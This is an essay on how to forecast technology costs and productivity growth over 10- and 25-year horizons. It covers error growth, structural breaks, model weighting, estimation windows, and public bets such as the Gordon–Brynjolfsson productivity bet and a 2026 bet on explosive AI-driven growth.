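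Forecasters can also score well by giving a low probability to a rare event that happens not to occur. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5 per cent, and the non-experts put it at 13 per cent. No such attack occurred by 2022, and the experts had the better average score over the 10- and 25-year forecasts, 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear war had begun before 2007, their score would have been worse than the non-experts', 0.85 against 0.73. The absence of a war doesn't show which group estimated the risk correctly, because the true chance could have been well above 5 per cent.

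## How should a 10- or 25-year forecast allow for breaks?

Hardly any of the forecasters of the 1960s and 1970s gave a range with their predictions. To choose a range, a forecaster has to know how quickly errors grow with the forecast horizon. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured this growth in forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer.

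### Errors in past forecasts of cost

Farmer and Lafond treated the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift. To forecast from a past year, they averaged the five most recent yearly changes and extended that rate from the latest known cost. They repeated this for every year and horizon their records allowed, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

If the yearly shocks are independent, a forecast h years ahead based on m years of data has an error with a variance of

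s²(h + h²/m),

where s is the typical size of a shock. The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the drift. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of s²/m, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake every year, so after h years the variance is h² times as large. The table uses 20 years of data and shocks of 10 log points, and gives one standard deviation in log points.

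| Years ahead | Future shocks alone | Misjudged drift alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 22 | 39 |
| 25 | 50 | 56 | 75 |

Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks. Shocks of 10 log points are typical for a technology whose cost falls by about 10 log points a year. Over 25 years, the central forecast is that its cost falls 12-fold, and in about two cases out of three the fall should be between 6-fold and 26-fold.

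Even that range is too narrow. The squared errors in the historical tests were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, because an unusually good or bad year was often followed by another like it. Farmer and Lafond's adjusted formula allows for this, and in the example it gives 52 log points at ten years and 102 at 25. They also applied it to solar modules, whose price had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980, and estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

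A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that Wright's law, which uses cumulative production, produced only slightly better forecasts than a trend over time. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

The choice of technologies probably makes costs look more predictable than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the time could not have known which to drop. Of the remaining 53, 39 are chemicals, plastics or metals, and few of the series are long enough to test a 25-year forecast.

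### When the drift itself changes

The simple formula assumes that the drift is constant and that the forecaster only has to estimate it. If the drift can change, the estimate may be partly out of date, and the drift may change again after the forecast is made.

Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks, but several of the technologies they studied had them, so the measured errors include the effects of breaks. They concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Errors grew no faster with the horizon than the formula predicts, which supports this conclusion. Frequent changes in slope would have made them grow faster, because each change adds to the error in every later year.

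A forecaster who uses the adjusted formula has therefore already allowed for the usual number of breaks and should not add them again. The simple formula is different, especially if the forecaster estimated the shocks from a stretch without breaks. Suppose breaks come at random, once in 30 years on average. The chance of at least one within h years is

1 − e^(−h/30),

which is 28 per cent for ten years and 57 per cent for 25. The average interval is hard to know. If it is 15 years, the chances are 49 and 81 per cent, and if it is 60 years, they are 15 and 34 per cent. US productivity growth changed pace around 1973, 1995 and 2005, or about once every 24 years between 1948 and 2019.

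The effect of a break depends on when it comes. A rise of one percentage point in the growth rate adds 20 log points by year 25 if it happens in year 5, but only 5 if it happens in year 20. If breaks are independent, equally likely to raise or lower growth, and typically of size d, averaging over all possible dates adds

(d²/30) × h³/3

to the variance of the forecast. Because of the h³, breaks matter far more at 25 years than at ten. The table compares the technology above with a much steadier measure, whose shocks and slope changes are both 1.5 points, roughly as in US productivity. The forecaster again has 20 years of data.

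| Measure | 10 years, no breaks | 10 years, with breaks | 25 years, no breaks | 25 years, with breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks of 10, slope changes of 2 | 39 | 39 | 75 | 79 |
| Shocks of 1.5, slope changes of 1.5 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 11 | 23 |

The possibility of breaks hardly widens the range for the noisy technology, but it doubles the 25-year error for the steady one. Forecasters are most likely to be overconfident about a smooth series, because its past variation is too small to suggest a wide range.

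### Weighting three readings of the same past

A forecaster may also be unsure what has already happened. The three invented series introduced at the start all grew by 60 log points over 20 years, but A accelerated steadily, B had a break in year ten and C grew at a constant rate. The forecaster can weight each of these patterns by the probability that it is the right one, instead of choosing between them.

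Each reading's weight is proportional to how plausible it was beforehand, multiplied by how well it explains the data. If the three readings seemed equally plausible beforehand, and the data favour each of A and B over C by 2 to 1 (a BIC difference of about 1.4), the weights are in the ratio 2:2:1.

| Reading | Weight | Growth over next 10 years (log points) | Growth over next 25 years (log points) |
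|---|---|---|---|
| A, steady acceleration | 40% | 45 | 131.25 |
| B, recent break | 40% | 35 | 87.5 |
| C, steady trend | 20% | 30 | 75 |
| Weighted average | | 38 | 102.5 |

The average doesn't show how much the readings differ. Their standard deviation is 6 log points at ten years and 24 at 25. Each reading also has its own forecast error, which is 9.5 log points at ten years and 15 at 25 if yearly shocks of 3 log points accumulate. Adding the two variances gives a total standard deviation of about 11 log points at ten years and 28 at 25. Uncertainty about which reading is right accounts for 29 per cent of the variance in the ten-year forecast and 72 per cent in the 25-year forecast.

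The chance that the measure at least triples over 25 years is 40 per cent. Nearly all of that chance comes from A, since tripling is unlikely under B and very unlikely under C. If the forecaster moves 20 percentage points of weight from A to B, the average ten-year forecast falls by only 2 log points, but the chance of tripling over 25 years falls to 23 per cent. Past data barely distinguish A from B, so the split between them depends mostly on the forecaster's view of what drives the growth and whether it can keep speeding up.

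Averaging the candidates' forecasts fails if one of the candidates is a hyperbola. The hyperbola that fits the same 20 years reaches infinity before year 41, so giving it even a 1 per cent weight makes the average 25-year forecast infinite but hardly changes the median. A forecaster who takes hyperbolic growth seriously should therefore give a median and the probabilities of particular outcomes.

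The possibility of further breaks can shift the central forecast as well as widen the range. If B is right, but each year there is about a one-in-30 chance that growth falls permanently from 3.5 to 2.5 per cent, expected growth over 25 years drops from 87.5 log points to 79.5. Over ten years it drops by only 1.5 log points.

### How much old data to use

A forecaster who suspects a break has to decide how many years of data from before the break to include when estimating the new growth rate. Pesaran and Timmermann found in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2006) that including some of those years can give the best forecast.

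A simple case shows how many to include. Suppose growth changed by d points n years ago, yearly shocks have size s, and the forecaster averages growth over those n years and the k years before them. The old years bias the estimate by dk/(n + k), while the shocks give it a variance of s²/(n + k). The sum of the squared bias and the variance is smallest when old years make up this share of the window:

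k/(n + k) = s²/(2nd²).

If the right-hand side is 1 or more, the forecaster should use all the data.

With shocks of 3 points and a one-point change in growth eight years ago, the forecaster should include about ten years from before the change, or 56 per cent of the window. The typical error in the estimated growth rate is then 0.90 points, compared with 1.06 using only the eight years since the change and 0.93 using a 40-year window. If growth changed by two points, however, the best window includes only one year from before the change, and the error with a 40-year window rises to 1.67. Using 40 years instead of only the last eight therefore reduces the error slightly after the smaller change but increases it much more after the larger one.

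The formula requires the size and date of the break, which the forecaster usually doesn't know. One compromise is to average the forecasts from several windows. Choosing a window is easier when growth has changed by far more than a typical shock. If the Epoch Capabilities Index really went from 6 to 14 points a year, and yearly shocks are about 2 points, two years of data from after the change are better than any longer window.

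Short windows have done badly at forecasting US productivity growth. The Economic Policy Institute's *It makes no sense to 'nowcast' productivity growth* compares forecasts that assume the average growth rate over a past window will continue for the next five years. For nonfarm businesses, the average error was 1.25 percentage points with a one-year window, 0.86 with five years, 0.88 with 20 and 0.76 with 40. The official series starts in 1947, so the 40-year window could only be tested from the late 1980s, and those years may have been easier to forecast. Farmer and Lafond also found that errors shrank as they lengthened the window from 4 to 16 years, by about as much as they would expect if drifts never changed.

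### The Gordon–Brynjolfsson bet

Forecasters can keep adjusting weights and windows without ever being clearly wrong. A bet makes this harder, because both sides have to agree on a measure and a date, and the loser pays. Kevin Kelly, who founded the betting site Long Bets with Stewart Brand in 2002, writes in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* that the site is meant to encourage responsibility in making predictions.

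Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon registered their bet on US productivity there. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in private businesses outside farming grows by an average of more than 1.8 per cent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The terms appear in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a post by one of Brynjolfsson's business partners. Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1 per cent in the 2010s. Brynjolfsson expected AI to raise growth after a delay while companies reorganised.

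The two made a friendly bet, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). Philenews' *Το μέλλον της εργασίας με A* reports that they made it in a San Diego bar and that the $400 stake will go to charity.

Brynjolfsson is ahead. Productivity grew by 2.2 per cent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune. It has to grow by only about 1 per cent a year from then until the end of 2029 to average 1.8 per cent over the whole period.

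Brynjolfsson could therefore win even if there was no lasting break. If growth fell back at once to 1.5 per cent a year, its average in 2007–19, he would still have about a two-in-three chance of winning with the post-war noise of 4 points in quarterly growth, and about five in six if the noise has halved. In August 2026, before the strong third-quarter figures came out, 14 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* put his chance at 66 per cent.

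Revisions could still make the bet much closer. If they cut average growth since 2019 by 0.2 points, as large a change as the rise that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in March 2026, Brynjolfsson would need growth of about 1.4 per cent a year over the remaining years, up from about 1.0.

The bet also doesn't test whether AI caused the growth. If Carollo and colleagues are right that the pickup has older causes, Brynjolfsson could win for reasons other than the one he gave. He could also win if growth merely returned to its post-war average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts that average at 2.1 per cent a year since 1947, which is above the 1.8 per cent he needs.

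### Why 25-year bets are rare

Long Bets had only 29 registered bets by February 2017, almost 15 years after it opened, according to Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. One reason is that the site holds the stakes until the bet ends and invests them cautiously. Gwern assumes that the stakes earn 3 per cent a year there, compared with 7 per cent in the stock market. Both sides must bet the same amount, so the winner's charity gets twice the original stake plus interest. Betting is then the better choice only if

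2p × 1.03^t > 1.07^t,

where p is the chance of winning and t the number of years. For a ten-year bet, p has to be at least 73 per cent. Beyond about 18 years, even someone certain to win would do better by investing the money and giving it to the charity later.

The programmer who wrote the site's first software accepted this analysis in a comment on Gwern's *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, but said that people use the site to make a point publicly, not to raise the most money. People may bet $400 for that reason, but they are less likely to tie up large sums for 25 years, and a small stake is a weak sign of confidence.

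If the two sides keep their money until the bet is settled, the loser may not pay. Suppose the eventual loser has a 2 per cent chance each year of dying, going bankrupt or deciding not to honour the bet. The chance that the winner gets nothing is then 18 per cent for a ten-year bet and 40 per cent for a 25-year bet. Leaving the money with a third party removes most of this risk but ties up the money again.

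*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a larger bet, agreed in August 2026, that deals with several of these problems. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, by the end of 2033, US output per person, after inflation, rises within a year to at least 15 per cent above its previous peak. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win if it doesn't. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, which implies a 20 per cent chance of such growth. Because output is compared with its previous peak, recovery from a recession doesn't count towards the 15 per cent.

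The two sides keep their money until the bet ends, so each has to rely on the other's reputation for payment. The stakes rise with consumer prices. The bet ends early if the growth arrives early, and later revisions to the data can't reopen it.

They also planned for a neutral arbiter to decide if the official series ends or the result is disputed. Over 25 years this is a serious risk, because statistical agencies change their methods and researchers replace AI benchmarks once models can solve them. An arbiter can choose a substitute series, but that choice may decide who wins.

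The hardest problem is that money may be worth less if growth explodes. People may be so rich that $40,000 hardly matters to them, or the change may be so disruptive that nobody can spend it. Suppose a dollar would then be worth half as much to a bettor. At odds of 4 to 1, the bettor must put the chance of explosive growth at 33 per cent or more, instead of 20, for the bet to be worthwhile. If a dollar would be worth a tenth as much, the chance must be at least 71 per cent. The odds people accept can therefore understate how likely they think explosive growth is. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, which may make the money more valuable if growth explodes.

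### Betting on early signs

Instead of waiting 25 years, forecasters could bet on what their forecasts imply for the first five. This works badly for series A and B because their growth over those five years differs by only 3.75 log points (21.25 for A and 17.5 for B). The table shows how often the wrong side would win a bet on whether growth ends up above or below the halfway point between them, with noise of 3 log points.

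| Years from now | Gap between A and B (log points) | Wrong side wins, if shocks fade | Wrong side wins, if shocks last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.75 | 27% | 39% |
| 10 | 10 | 5% | 30% |
| 25 | 43.75 | under 0.1% | 7% |

If shocks last, the result of a five-year bet is weak evidence. A forecaster who thought A and B equally likely, and then saw A's side win, should raise the probability of A only to 61 per cent.

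A single year of data is even weaker evidence of a break. Before 2025 began, 38 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 42 per cent chance that US productivity would grow by at least 2 per cent that year. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson estimated 2025 growth at around 2.7 per cent, though he acknowledged that confirming a trend takes several quarters (The Decoder, *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*). By November the official figure was 2.3 per cent (Parkiet, *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, 2026). With yearly noise of 2 points, growth of at least 2 per cent is only about 1.35 times as likely if the trend has risen to 2.2 per cent as if it is still 1.5. Observing such growth would therefore raise a 50 per cent belief in a break to 57 per cent.

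The economist Nick Bloom also expects two possible effects of AI on growth to be hard to tell apart for many years. His slides for *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, 2026) describe one future in which AI reinforces itself and growth explodes, and another in which the tasks AI cannot speed up hold growth back.

Early bets are more informative when the measure is less noisy or the two readings differ more. The right side would win a five-year bet on A against B four times in five only if lasting yearly shocks were no larger than about 1 log point. Few measures of technology are that steady, so forecasters would do better to bet on something closer to the cause of the growth. For example, if one forecaster expects acceleration because AI will do a growing share of research, and another expects that share to level off, they could bet on the share.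 They would still have to agree on how to measure it and on whether a higher share leads to faster growth.
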